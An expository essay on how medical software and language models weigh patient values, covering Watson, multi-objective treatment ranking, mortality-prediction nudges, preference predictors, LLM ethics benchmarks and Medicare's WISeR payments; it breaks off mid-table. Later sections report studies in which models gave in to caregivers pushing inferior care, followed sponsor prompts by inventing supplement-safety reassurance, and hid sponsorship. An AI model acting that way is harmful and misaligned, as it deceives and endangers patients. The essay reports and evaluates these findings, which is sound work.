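She concluded that such systems risk returning medicine to the days when doctors decided for their patients. She proposed "value-flexible" design, in which the software can rank options by different values for different people. She also thought this design could prompt doctors to discuss values with their patients, which they often fail to do.

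The third premise is slightly imprecise. Watson's rankings used disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back, and a treatment can extend that without extending life. This strengthens her case, because the ranking might not suit even a patient who only wanted to live as long as possible.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that Watson was machine learning and that calling it AI exaggerated the threat. But a fixed ranking has the same effect on the patient whatever the software is called. Di Nucci also argued that McDougall had drawn a general conclusion from one version of one product, and that machine learning could take account of individual values better than overworked oncologists can. He and McDougall both want the software to reflect the patient's values, but they disagree about what it is likely to do. McDougall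 replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

Di Nucci's better objection is that Watson only advised, while the doctor and patient decided. Human doctors rank options too, and he thought an algorithm might pressure patients less than a doctor does. That is possible, but a doctor can explain why she prefers surgery, and a patient can ask her what she would do if side effects mattered more.

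He also worried that adding patients' values to the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A doctor who sees only that monitoring scores 0.84 cannot tell how much of the score comes from evidence and how much from the patient's preferences. Designers can avoid this by first showing the survival and side-effect figures for each option, then separately showing how the options rank given the patient's values.

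*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) proposes testing how such software affects autonomy by measuring value-congruence, or how well patients' choices match what they say matters to them. The measure comes from research on decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help patients compare treatments. In the surgery example, a hospital could count how many patients on each side of the 0.10 line chose the option that suited them, with and without the software.

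### Computing the best treatment for every weighting

A method that keeps evidence and values apart was already available when McDougall wrote. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, worked out which treatment is best under every possible weighting, without first asking patients for theirs. With two goals, such as relief of symptoms and freedom from side effects, the formula is

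value = (1 − δ) × score on symptoms + δ × score on side effects

A patient who cares only about symptoms has a δ of 0, and one who cares only about side effects has a δ of 1. As δ rises, each treatment's value follows a straight line, and the best treatment is the one whose line is highest at that point. One of their illustrations has four treatments, labeled A to D here:

| Treatment | Value at δ = 0 | Value at δ = 1 | Best when δ is |
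|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | Below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | Between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | Above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | Never |

B beats D on both goals, so a doctor can set D aside. For the other three, the patient sees the range of preferences that each one suits, which Lizotte and his colleagues call "inverse preference elicitation". A patient whose δ is close to 0.43 can see that A and B would serve her about equally well. The researchers suggest that less important considerations, such as the dosing schedule or the price, could then decide between them. Cost control is easiest to defend in such cases, because the patient gives up very little.

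Treatment for a chronic illness involves several decisions, so the method works backward. For each δ, it finds the best second treatment, then the best first treatment assuming the patient will go on to receive that second one. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, points out that this assumes patients' preferences stay the same over time and can be described by a weighted sum. A patient who has just gained 20 kilograms, for example, may well feel differently about weight gain than she did before.

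Lizotte and colleagues tried the method on data from CATIE, an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia. Most patients started on one of five drugs, chosen at random, and could later switch to another. The two goals were reducing symptoms and limiting body weight, because many of these drugs cause serious weight gain.

| Patients | Best drug if only symptoms count | Best drug if only body weight counts | Never best |
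|---|---|---|---|
| Starting treatment | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Switching because of side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms are milder | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |
| Switching because the first drug did not work | Clozapine | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine (analyzed as one group) | Neither |

In the last group, clozapine came out best for everyone except patients who were strongly concerned about their weight. Yet clozapine is much more toxic than the alternatives, which was not among the goals, and doctors regard it as a last resort. Patients can weight only the outcomes the developer has included, so the choice of outcomes still needs the same kind of scrutiny as a prediction target. When the researchers added quality of life as a third goal, they no longer found any starting drug that was wrong for every patient.

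The analysis gives no measure of uncertainty and does not correct for missing data. Rescaling the score for a goal changes what a given weight means, as in any weighted sum. When the researchers multiplied the body-weight score by 50, the same three drugs remained in the same order, but two of them were best only for values of δ very close to zero. A usable version would therefore need to put the trade-off in terms patients can picture, such as how many kilograms they would accept gaining to stop hearing voices.

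Newer methods estimate the weights from what patients report. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) describes one that uses patients' answers to questions and their satisfaction at the end of treatment. It recovered the weights more accurately in a simulation modeled on CATIE, with about 200 patients. The simulation assumed that researchers knew the correct form of the relationship between preferences and answers, which they would not know with real patients.

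### Prompting doctors to ask

Software can also prompt a doctor to ask what the patient wants, with no numbers involved. Most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of their goals, partly because oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to increase serious illness conversations, which are structured talks about the patient's priorities, goals and understanding of the illness. The study included 78 clinicians at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics.

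An algorithm used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email showing how many conversations they had held and how many their colleagues had. The email also linked to a list of up to six patients with upcoming appointments who had the highest risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, clinicians who had not opted out got a text message reminding them to consider a conversation. The clinics began using the prompts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare clinics with and without prompts over the same weeks.

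In the first 16 weeks, conversations took place at 15.2% of appointments with high-risk patients, compared with 3.6% without prompts. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, reported results after 40 weeks for 20,506 patients:

| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, appointments with high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
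| Conversations, all appointments | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Enrolled in hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The changes in intensive care and hospice were not statistically significant. Conversations increased most among people on Medicaid, from 0.9% to 5.2% of appointments, which is encouraging because this group has historically had fewer of them.

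About 65% of the high-risk patients on the lists were still alive at the end of the study. That many false alarms is acceptable when each one leads to a conversation about goals, which can be useful at any stage of cancer. Using the same 10% cutoff to decide when to stop treatment would be indefensible.

Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues then tried prompting patients as well, in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (2024). In the new trial, they kept the text reminders for all 4,450 high-risk patients and sent some of them a three-question survey before their appointment. The share of patients who had a conversation within six months rose from 11.2% to 14.1% when the patient received the survey and the doctor also received comparisons with colleagues. Neither addition worked alone, and aggressive care at the end of life did not change significantly.

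Chi, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, likewise found that mortality alerts made a documented discussion about five times as likely among hospital patients. All three papers use a particular kind of note in the health record as a proxy for a conversation. A doctor under pressure from weekly comparisons could complete the note after a hurried talk, so a hospital should sometimes ask patients whether anyone listened to them.

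### Did patients know about the prediction?

The emails and texts in the first Penn trial went only to clinicians. The university's ethics board waived informed consent because it considered the risk minimal, so a patient could have had a conversation about dying without learning that an algorithm had prompted it.

Not telling patients about these systems was common practice. *Patients aren't being told about the AI systems advising their care* (Robbins and Brodwin, 2020), a STAT investigation, described an emerging consensus among doctors, hospital executives and developers that there was little to gain from mentioning them. They feared that AI would take over the conversation and distract patients from what they could do about their health. STAT asked four people who had been in hospital with serious conditions whether they would want to know if such a tool were advising their doctor. Three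 said they would not, and one argued forcefully for disclosure.

Larger surveys support telling patients when AI is used in their care. Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites one in which 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about it. The paper also explains that informed consent requires doctors to disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient's decision, and that many patients would think differently about care that AI had guided.

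Hospitals can tell patients that they use predictions without disclosing the predictions. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, residents said that patients should choose whether to learn how much time they might have left. Clinicians in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* worried that patients would come across a machine's prognosis in their online records with nobody there to explain it. A clinic could tell all its patients at registration that software helps doctors decide when to discuss goals, and ask whether they would want to hear an estimate. Telling everyone avoids alarming the patients the software flags. In Takvorian and colleagues' survey, 88.3% of those who answered wanted "all the details" from their care team, but the rest need a way to decline.

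### Telling savings and wishes apart

*Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (2024) used data from the original trial and found that the prompts were also associated with much lower spending. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the savings came to $13,747 for each of the 957 patients in the prompted group who died, more than $13 million in total. Most of the savings came from less chemotherapy, fewer other cancer treatments and fewer office visits.

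Autonomy, outcomes and cost can all favor the same decision. Stopping chemotherapy that a dying patient doesn't want respects her wishes, makes her last weeks better and saves money. Some projects state these aims together. Saleska, Moore and colleagues (2025), who combined AI mortality estimates with training for clinicians, write that discussing goals lets patients say how they want to spend the end of their lives and can reduce unnecessary costs.

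But spending at Penn also fell for patients with no recorded conversation. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, told Penn LDI that the prompts may have influenced decisions without leading to a documented talk, and that COVID-19, which arrived during the study, may explain part of the savings. Some doctors may have talked with patients and not written it down. Others may have cut back treatment just because they learned the patient was likely to die. Only the conversations would show respect for the patient's wishes, and the spending figures don't show which happened.

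In Takvorian and colleagues' survey, 62.1% of the 1,166 patients who responded were willing to go through "everything" to possibly live longer, which is a reason for caution. Suppose 60 of 100 hypothetical patients want more chemotherapy and 40 do not. One program stops it for 20 people who don't want it. Another stops it for 20 people chosen at random, about 12 of whom want it. Both programs save the same amount and reduce late chemotherapy equally, so neither measure distinguishes them.

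A hospital can tell these programs apart only by comparing each patient's recorded wishes with the treatment that followed, counting both wanted treatment that the patient didn't get and unwanted treatment that the patient did get. Manz and colleagues measured neither this nor quality of life. Before starting, the hospital should also write down whether it would continue the program if the conversations led patients to ask for more treatment. If it would not, saving money is a larger part of the objective than the program's description suggests.

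How a clinic is paid also matters. Parikh said that not all the Penn clinics were on value-based payment, which rewards providers for results or savings, so they probably still had some incentive to give chemotherapy. Profit is therefore an unlikely explanation for the decline. But a clinic whose contract lets it keep savings would have a financial reason to steer the conversation, even if it used the same software and text messages.

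### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

When a patient is unconscious, the family usually speaks for them, but relatives may never have discussed the situation with the patient and can find the decision agonizing. Some researchers propose a patient preference predictor, a model that estimates what the patient would choose. It could rely on what similar people say they would want or learn from the patient's own messages and records. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (Belanger, 2025) reports that researchers have considered the idea for more than a decade, and that some experts increasingly see digital "clones" of patients as inevitable. The clones would help families, doctors and ethics boards make decisions that fit the patient's values.

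The argument for predicting what a patient would choose when she can't decide for herself is that her own view should govern, and a better estimate of it respects her more than a relative's guess does. A prediction might also relieve a daughter who fears that she is choosing for her own sake rather than her mother's. The main argument against is that even an accurate prediction is not a decision the patient made. If 70% of people like her would refuse a ventilator, a model that predicts refusal for all of them is wrong about the other 30%, who are unable to object.

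The two errors also differ in severity. Continuing life support that someone would have refused can be cruel, but the family can still stop it later, while withdrawing it usually cannot be undone. If a wrongful withdrawal is nine times as bad as a wrongful continuation, the rule for setting cutoffs requires at least 90% confidence that the patient would refuse before withdrawing life support.

The data for training a model to predict what an incapacitated patient would want are imperfect, as they are for other targets. Surveys record what mostly healthy people imagine they would want. Past decisions about life support partly reflect what doctors advised and what families could bear. Researchers can check predictions against the answers of people who can still speak for themselves, but those people may differ from the patients for whom doctors would use the model.

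Money could also influence the predictions. In an opinion piece for Fox News, a group of neurosurgeons warned that an algorithm biased toward withdrawing life support might save Medicare money, while one biased toward expensive treatment could earn money for a hospital. They found even the appearance of such a motive alarming. Anyone who supplies a predictor should therefore report how often it errs in each direction, and should earn the same amount whatever it predicts.

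Bisson and colleagues suggest that AI agents work from structured preference profiles containing advance directives (written instructions for future care), surveys of values and optional questions about ethics. Patients could update their profiles, and a human would have to step in before any irreversible outcome. A hospital could add a predictor to estimate preferences missing from a profile. To let patients decide how it is used, the hospital could ask them, while they are well enough to answer, whether they would want their family to see a prediction and how much it should count.

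### Preferences that are uninformed or unaffordable

Letting patients set the weights assumes that their stated preferences should be decisive. A patient may fear a side effect she misunderstands, or agree to "everything" without knowing what a third round of chemotherapy involves. The way software presents its results can also change what people choose. Debrabander and Mertes analyze this using an account of autonomy as rational decision-making, in which both the choice and how a person reaches it matter.

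When a patient misunderstands her options, it makes sense to explain them again, perhaps with the help of someone who has lived with the side effect, and then ask her again. Her misunderstanding is a poor reason to replace her weighting with the average patient's, because that average comes from people who may be just as badly informed. If she understands and still refuses, the firm limit applies.

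Cost is harder to handle. Imagine a patient whose w is 0.04, so surgery suits her better on health grounds. Surgery would cost her $6,000 and monitoring $500, and she chooses monitoring because she has to pay the rent. A model trained on patients' choices would overestimate how much she minds the side effect, and might then recommend monitoring to other patients with low incomes. It would treat her inability to pay as a preference, much as the care-management algorithm treated low spending as good health. Nursing-home records have the same flaw. Judith Sullivan stayed on at her own expense, but someone who could not afford to do so would have gone home and appeared in the data to be ready to leave.

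The patient may most want to keep the $5,500 for her family, so ignoring the bill would not respect her either. Software can ask which option she would choose if both cost her the same, then ask again with the real prices, and store the two answers separately. She can act on whichever answer she likes. If her answers differ, the price changed her choice, and the hospital can look for financial help before she decides. An insurer that reports how many members "prefer" the cheaper treatment should have to use their equal-price answers.

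## Measuring the priorities of language models that give medical advice

Patients can supply their own weights only if the software has a formula that uses them. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no such formula. Developers train it on huge amounts of text and then on ratings of its replies, without entering a number for how much a patient's refusal of treatment counts against a longer life. It still recommends one treatment over another, so it acts as if it had weights, and researchers have begun to estimate them from its recommendations.

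### Four principles and a way to infer their weights

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built a test called ValuePrism around four principles that are standard in medical ethics:

- Autonomy means respecting the patient's right to make informed decisions about their own care.
- Beneficence means acting to improve the patient's health or well-being.
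- Nonmaleficence means avoiding foreseeable harm to the patient.
- Justice means sharing benefits, risks and resources fairly among patients.

The framework leaves its principles unranked by design. Cost is not a separate principle and falls under justice, because other patients also have a claim on the same money.

ValuePrism has 50 dilemmas, each with two recommendations that a reasonable doctor could make. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted 110 candidate cases. Physicians rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. Each option is tagged +1 for every ethical principle it promotes, −1 for every one it violates and 0 where it is neutral. In one case a doctor must decide whether to hold a patient against their will in a psychiatric emergency. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

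Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once. The researchers put each case to 12 models ten times, telling them to answer as an experienced physician. Neither the physicians nor the models saw the tags.

To recover the weights, the researchers subtract the second option's tags from the first option's, which gives a difference Δ between −2 and 2 for each principle. They then find the weights a, b, n and j that best fit

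log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a × Δautonomy + b × Δbeneficence + n × Δnonmaleficence + j × Δjustice

where p is the share of answers that chose the first option. Suppose the alternative to holding the psychiatric patient promotes autonomy and is neutral on everything else. The differences are then −2, 1, 1 and −1. Someone with weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 would get a total of −0.6, which corresponds to choosing the hold 35% of the time. The method works in the other direction, from the choices in all 50 cases back to the weights.

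Finally, the researchers turn the weights into percentages that add up to 100. They divide each weight by 0.262, raise e to that power and take each result's share of the total. The weights in the example become 52% for autonomy, 24% for beneficence, 16% for nonmaleficence and 8% for justice. This step can make small differences look large. Adding 0.262 to one weight multiplies that principle's percentage, relative to the others, by 2.7, but in an evenly balanced case where Δ is 1, the same addition moves the probability of choosing an option only from 50% to about 57%.

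### Doctors disagreed and models repeated themselves

In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians. Its written explanations usually mentioned principles on both sides, so someone reading a single answer could not tell that the model would rarely reach a different conclusion if asked again.

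Eight of the 12 models were within the physicians' range, meaning that their percentages were no further from the pooled physicians' percentages than those of 95% of individual physicians were. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large came closest. The other four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the pooled physicians.

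These percentages depend on the tags, which doctors often disagree about. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time on average, and they mostly disagreed about whether a principle was at stake at all. With the new tags, the same models were still closest to the physicians, and mostly the same models were furthest away. But the top principle changed for six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of principles changed for ten. It is therefore fairly safe to say that GPT-5.2 was unusually far from these doctors, but much less safe to say which principle any model puts first.

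Another limit is that the cases force a choice, whereas a real doctor could ask another question, wait a day or find a compromise. Even without the instruction to choose, the models picked an option about 99% of the time. Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the cases for three of the models. Rewording changed fewer than 9% of recommendations, while reversing the sentences that carried the ethical conflict changed 23%. They take this as evidence that the models respond to values, though about three-quarters of the recommendations stayed the same when the ethically important details were reversed.

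The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mainly from academic medical centers. Fifty answers are few for estimating four weights, so part of the spread among the physicians is probably noise, which widens their range and makes it easier for a model to fall within it. OpenAI paid for some of the research. The results apply only to the model versions tested, and developers have since released newer ones.

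### One answer for millions of patients

Even a model in the middle of the physicians' range gives patients less chance of a differing second opinion than doctors do. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case, two picked at random will disagree about half the time. A patient who consults a second doctor therefore has a good chance of hearing the other side, while one who asks the same model again will almost always get the same answer.

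Similar patients should usually get similar advice, because which doctor a patient sees has little to do with what that patient values. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a decision, a model that answered at random in the same proportions would copy their disagreement without helping anybody. Having many doctors helps because patients can leave one whose priorities don't suit them, and because one doctor's bad judgment affects only that doctor's patients. Chandak and colleagues suggest consulting several models. This is feasible because the 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, though somebody would still have to choose the panel. For many of these decisions, it would be simpler to ask what the patient values before recommending anything.

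OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to OPB. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment to test how a chatbot's leanings affect actual care. The experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese public hospital, and some patients could use a chatbot before seeing the doctor. The chatbot attached warnings to most mentions of medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

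Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it, but prescribing and testing changed across the whole group offered it. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether patients were better off, since some of the prescriptions no longer written may have been unnecessary and others useful. They attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, because a bad drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit, while the patient or the health system pays for a needless test. If they are right, the developer's legal risk became part of the chatbot's objective without the hospital choosing it.

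### Rare diseases and the identity of the decision-maker

ValuePrism covers medicine broadly, while *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, including Chandak, 2026) covers rare diseases, where evidence is thin and one treatment can cost millions of dollars. GPT-4.1 wrote the dilemmas from databases of real diseases, and reviewers with medical or biomedical training checked whether they were realistic. Each of the final 208 dilemmas set two principles against each other. Eleven models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers counted how often the models chose each principle when it was one of the two options.

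Every model favored justice most often, between 57% and 70% of the time. The researchers divided justice into four kinds: helping those in greatest need, correcting disadvantage, distributing resources equally and producing the most benefit overall. Equal distribution accounted for the largest share of the justice choices. The researchers defined it as a question of whether a therapy costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that chose equality could therefore have been choosing not to pay for expensive care. A health service with a fixed budget can defend that position, but a family asking a chatbot about their child would probably not expect it. No doctors answered these dilemmas, so it is unclear whether the models favored justice more than doctors would have.

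The choices also varied with who was making the decision. In the GPT models, the odds of picking the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team was. For example, if a model chose autonomy in 30% of committee cases, odds 5.7 times as high would mean choosing it in 71% of individual cases. The odds of picking beneficence were also higher than with a committee, by a factor of 4.2 for individuals and 3.5 for medical teams. The odds of picking nonmaleficence did not clearly change, and there were too few justice cases without a committee to measure a difference.

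Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but their design can't establish one, because they compared different stories and never changed the decision-maker within one story. Committees tend to appear in cases about scarce places or money, where other patients' claims are stronger. Some shift is also appropriate, because a committee rationing a drug has to consider everyone who needs it, while a patient deciding whether to take it does not. It would be a serious fault if a hospital could change the advice about the same patient just by mentioning a committee, but nobody has tested whether this happens.

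The models also looked much more alike here than in ValuePrism. The two tests used different cases and formats, and format also had a large effect on measured errors in chatbot triage. The "values" a model shows in one test may not carry over to another.

### Deferring to a caregiver is not respecting the patient

A model could appear to give autonomy a high weight just because it agrees with whoever is typing. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user asks about someone else. They built 450 cases from clinical guidance, divided equally between older adults, children and animals. Each case had a plan that the guidance supported and an inferior alternative. A second model played the caregiver for up to five messages, either asking neutral questions or pressing for the inferior plan, and a third judged the tested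 model's replies.

| Model | Appropriate first reply to a neutral question | Later switched to inappropriate care, neutral caregiver | Switched, caregiver wanting the inferior plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
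| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The last two columns count only cases that the model had answered appropriately when asked neutrally. Most of the failures came after the first reply. In its first reply, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to 7.1% of the caregivers who wanted the inferior plan, and by its second it had given in to 42.0%. In one conversation it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's spit-up while still listing the clinical objections.

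The automatic judge probably overstated how much a caregiver's preference raised switching. On a matched sample, its labels showed an increase of 46.7 percentage points, while those of two medical trainees showed increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points.

For 112 of the cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues tested the same request from the patient and from the patient's adult child. A patient has the right to refuse the better plan, but her child doesn't have the right to refuse it for her just because he prefers another. If the models gave way out of respect for autonomy, they should have done so more often for the patient. Wanting the inferior plan raised switching by 35.4 points when the patient asked and 33.4 points when the child did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models also rarely asked what the patient wanted or suggested checking. They did so in 12.6% of the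 replies where they first went wrong, and in 17.5% of the final replies where they had not gone wrong.

For every model, the most effective way to press for the inferior plan was to question whether the better care was manageable. GPT-5.6 Sol then switched to the inferior plan in 65.2% of cases. Caregivers can have good reasons for raising this concern, since a plan that a daughter cannot carry out will not help her father. But she needs advice about getting help at home, which a model does not provide by simply approving the worse plan. Adding an instruction to put the patient's care first reduced switching in the children's cases from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so switching remained common.

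### When a sponsor writes the instructions

A model may defer to the company that offers it as a chatbot, as well as to the user. The company usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) wrote system prompts for sales assistants. Some were neutral, while the most extreme ordered the model to treat revenue as the only measure and leave out "caveats that create purchase hesitation". The health scenarios involved supplements, and the more profitable products carried more risk.

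Some of the replies were dangerous. Grok 4.1 told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from consulting a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro told a diabetic that a high-sugar supplement was "perfectly safe for your condition". Across all the subjects tested, the most common serious failure was inventing reassurance, such as a claim that a product was clinically tested. Under the strongest instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had a severe failure rate of 0% in health care, which shows that a model can resist this kind of pressure. The rate was between 24% and 40% for five other models, and 54% for Grok 4.1. There were only seven health scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged all the replies, including its own, although human raters largely agreed with its scores.

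Outside medicine, milder instructions have led models to favor a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggested to 23 models that they favor certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. In the trials that tested disclosure, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98% of the time. A model that resists open pressure to harm a user may therefore still not tell them about a sponsor.

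Disclosing that a chatbot's recommendation is sponsored may not stop it from steering people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. They chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted them and 22.4% of the time when a search engine placed them prominently. Most didn't notice the steering, and labeling books as sponsored did not significantly reduce it. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised to label them and keep them separate from replies and away from sensitive topics, according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) explains that a chatbot that manipulates people by exploiting a health vulnerability could be illegal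 in the European Union.

None of these experiments tested an insurer or a hospital as the sponsor. There is also little evidence of commercial steering in real health chatbots. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* identified two studies of commercial influence in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic steering.

An instruction to save money could be harder to detect than one to sell supplements, because it can work by omission. A patient can look up a product that a chatbot recommends, but not a rehabilitation stay that it never mentions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user removed the sponsor's influence in all 12 models tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. Such a request helps only people who suspect there is something to compare. However, an instruction to suggest the cheaper of two equally good drugs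 saves money without harming the patient's health. A fair test of an insurer's chatbot should therefore check whether the instruction made the advice worse and whether the patient could find out about it.

### What to test before release

The hospital, insurer or company that deploys a model should test the whole product, including the system prompt, because results for the bare model may not apply. It can take a set of realistic cases, change one thing at a time and run each version repeatedly:

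| Change only this | What should happen to the advice |
|---|---|
| The wording or the answer format | It stays the same |
| The patient's stated values | It changes when both options are medically reasonable |
| The speaker, from patient to relative | The medical facts stay the same, and the model asks what the patient wants |
| The decision-maker, from patient to committee | It changes only if other patients have a real claim on the resource |
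| The system prompt, with and without instructions about cost or products | No patient gets worse advice, and the model discloses the instruction when asked |
| The number of times the user pushes back | It changes only in response to new facts |

Testing whether a model responds to patients' values requires pairs of patients who differ only in what they want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) prompted the model to report whether the patient's values influenced its recommendation. But a model can report an influence that isn't there, so the deployer should compare the recommendations themselves. If they differ too little within pairs, adding an instruction may not fix the problem. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models respond unevenly when told to express a value more or less strongly.

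Testers should also pose as clinicians. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), which covers mental health, 41 models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers but 66% of replies to clinicians. The difference may be sensible, but a product that passed its tests with one group could behave differently with another. Testers who push back on a model's advice should sometimes demand care the patient doesn't need, as in *SycoEval-EM* (2026), where a simulated patient tries to talk the model into treatment that guidelines advise against. A model that gives in to pressure for both more and less care will waste money on some patients and undertreat others.

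Before seeing any results, the deployer should write down the priorities it wants the model to have and how many failures it will accept. Its own clinicians and patients should answer a sample of the same cases, since 25 volunteers from academic hospitals are a poor guide to what people want in a rural clinic. Williams and colleagues propose that regulators ask for a similar structured demonstration that a system's stated values, training and oversight are consistent with one another. The deployer should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the system prompt. A hospital has good reason not to buy a system if the vendor won't show it the system prompt, because the hospital then can't check for instructions about cost or products.

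## Writing the vendor's payment contract

A vendor's contract may pay it more when patients receive less care, which gives it a reason to save money even if no instruction in its software mentions cost. Companies rarely publish such contracts, and reporters had to piece EviCore's together from internal documents and former employees. But the government has published the formula for paying vendors in WISeR, the pilot that brought AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare in January 2026, so anyone can calculate in dollars what the contract rewards.

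### What WISeR is meant to do

WISeR stands for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to test it through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies review the requests, one in each state. The 13 services in the first year include epidural steroid injections for back pain, which are the most common, and electrical nerve stimulators. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists skin substitutes, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

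CMS chose services that it considered vulnerable to fraud, wasteful or of little value to patients. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson) reports that the agency cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending. Medicare had few checks before treatment, and less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, needed prior authorization in 2023, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. Yaver (2026), who thinks the pilot has gone badly, still sets out the argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that fee-for-service payment can encourage unneeded care.

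Prior authorization may benefit patients as well as taxpayers. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, notes that it could steer people away from treatments they don't need, though it could also delay necessary ones. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, describes all the procedures as low-value but adds that some patients might benefit from them. That is a reason to review requests individually instead of dropping the services from Medicare.

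A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the vendor review the bill before Medicare pays. The vendor should normally answer a request within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. Medicare's coverage rules stay the same, so the vendor's formal task is only to decide correctly whether each request meets them.

### What the vendor earns

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the calculation. For each denial that qualifies, which CMS calls a payable non-affirmation, the vendor earns

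payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid for the service in that state, at local prices, excluding the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's existing contractors refused in 2025 because the care was not medically necessary. CMS applies this discount so that vendors don't earn money from savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100% for a vendor that scores at least 85 out of 100 on CMS's quality measures, 95% for a score from 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower. CMS does not pay vendors for approvals.

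For a hypothetical service with a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10%, the vendor earns $2,000 × 0.9 × 0.25, or $450, for each payable denial. A vendor with the lowest quality score gets $405.

| Quality score | Payable denials per 100 requests | Payment per denial | Total |
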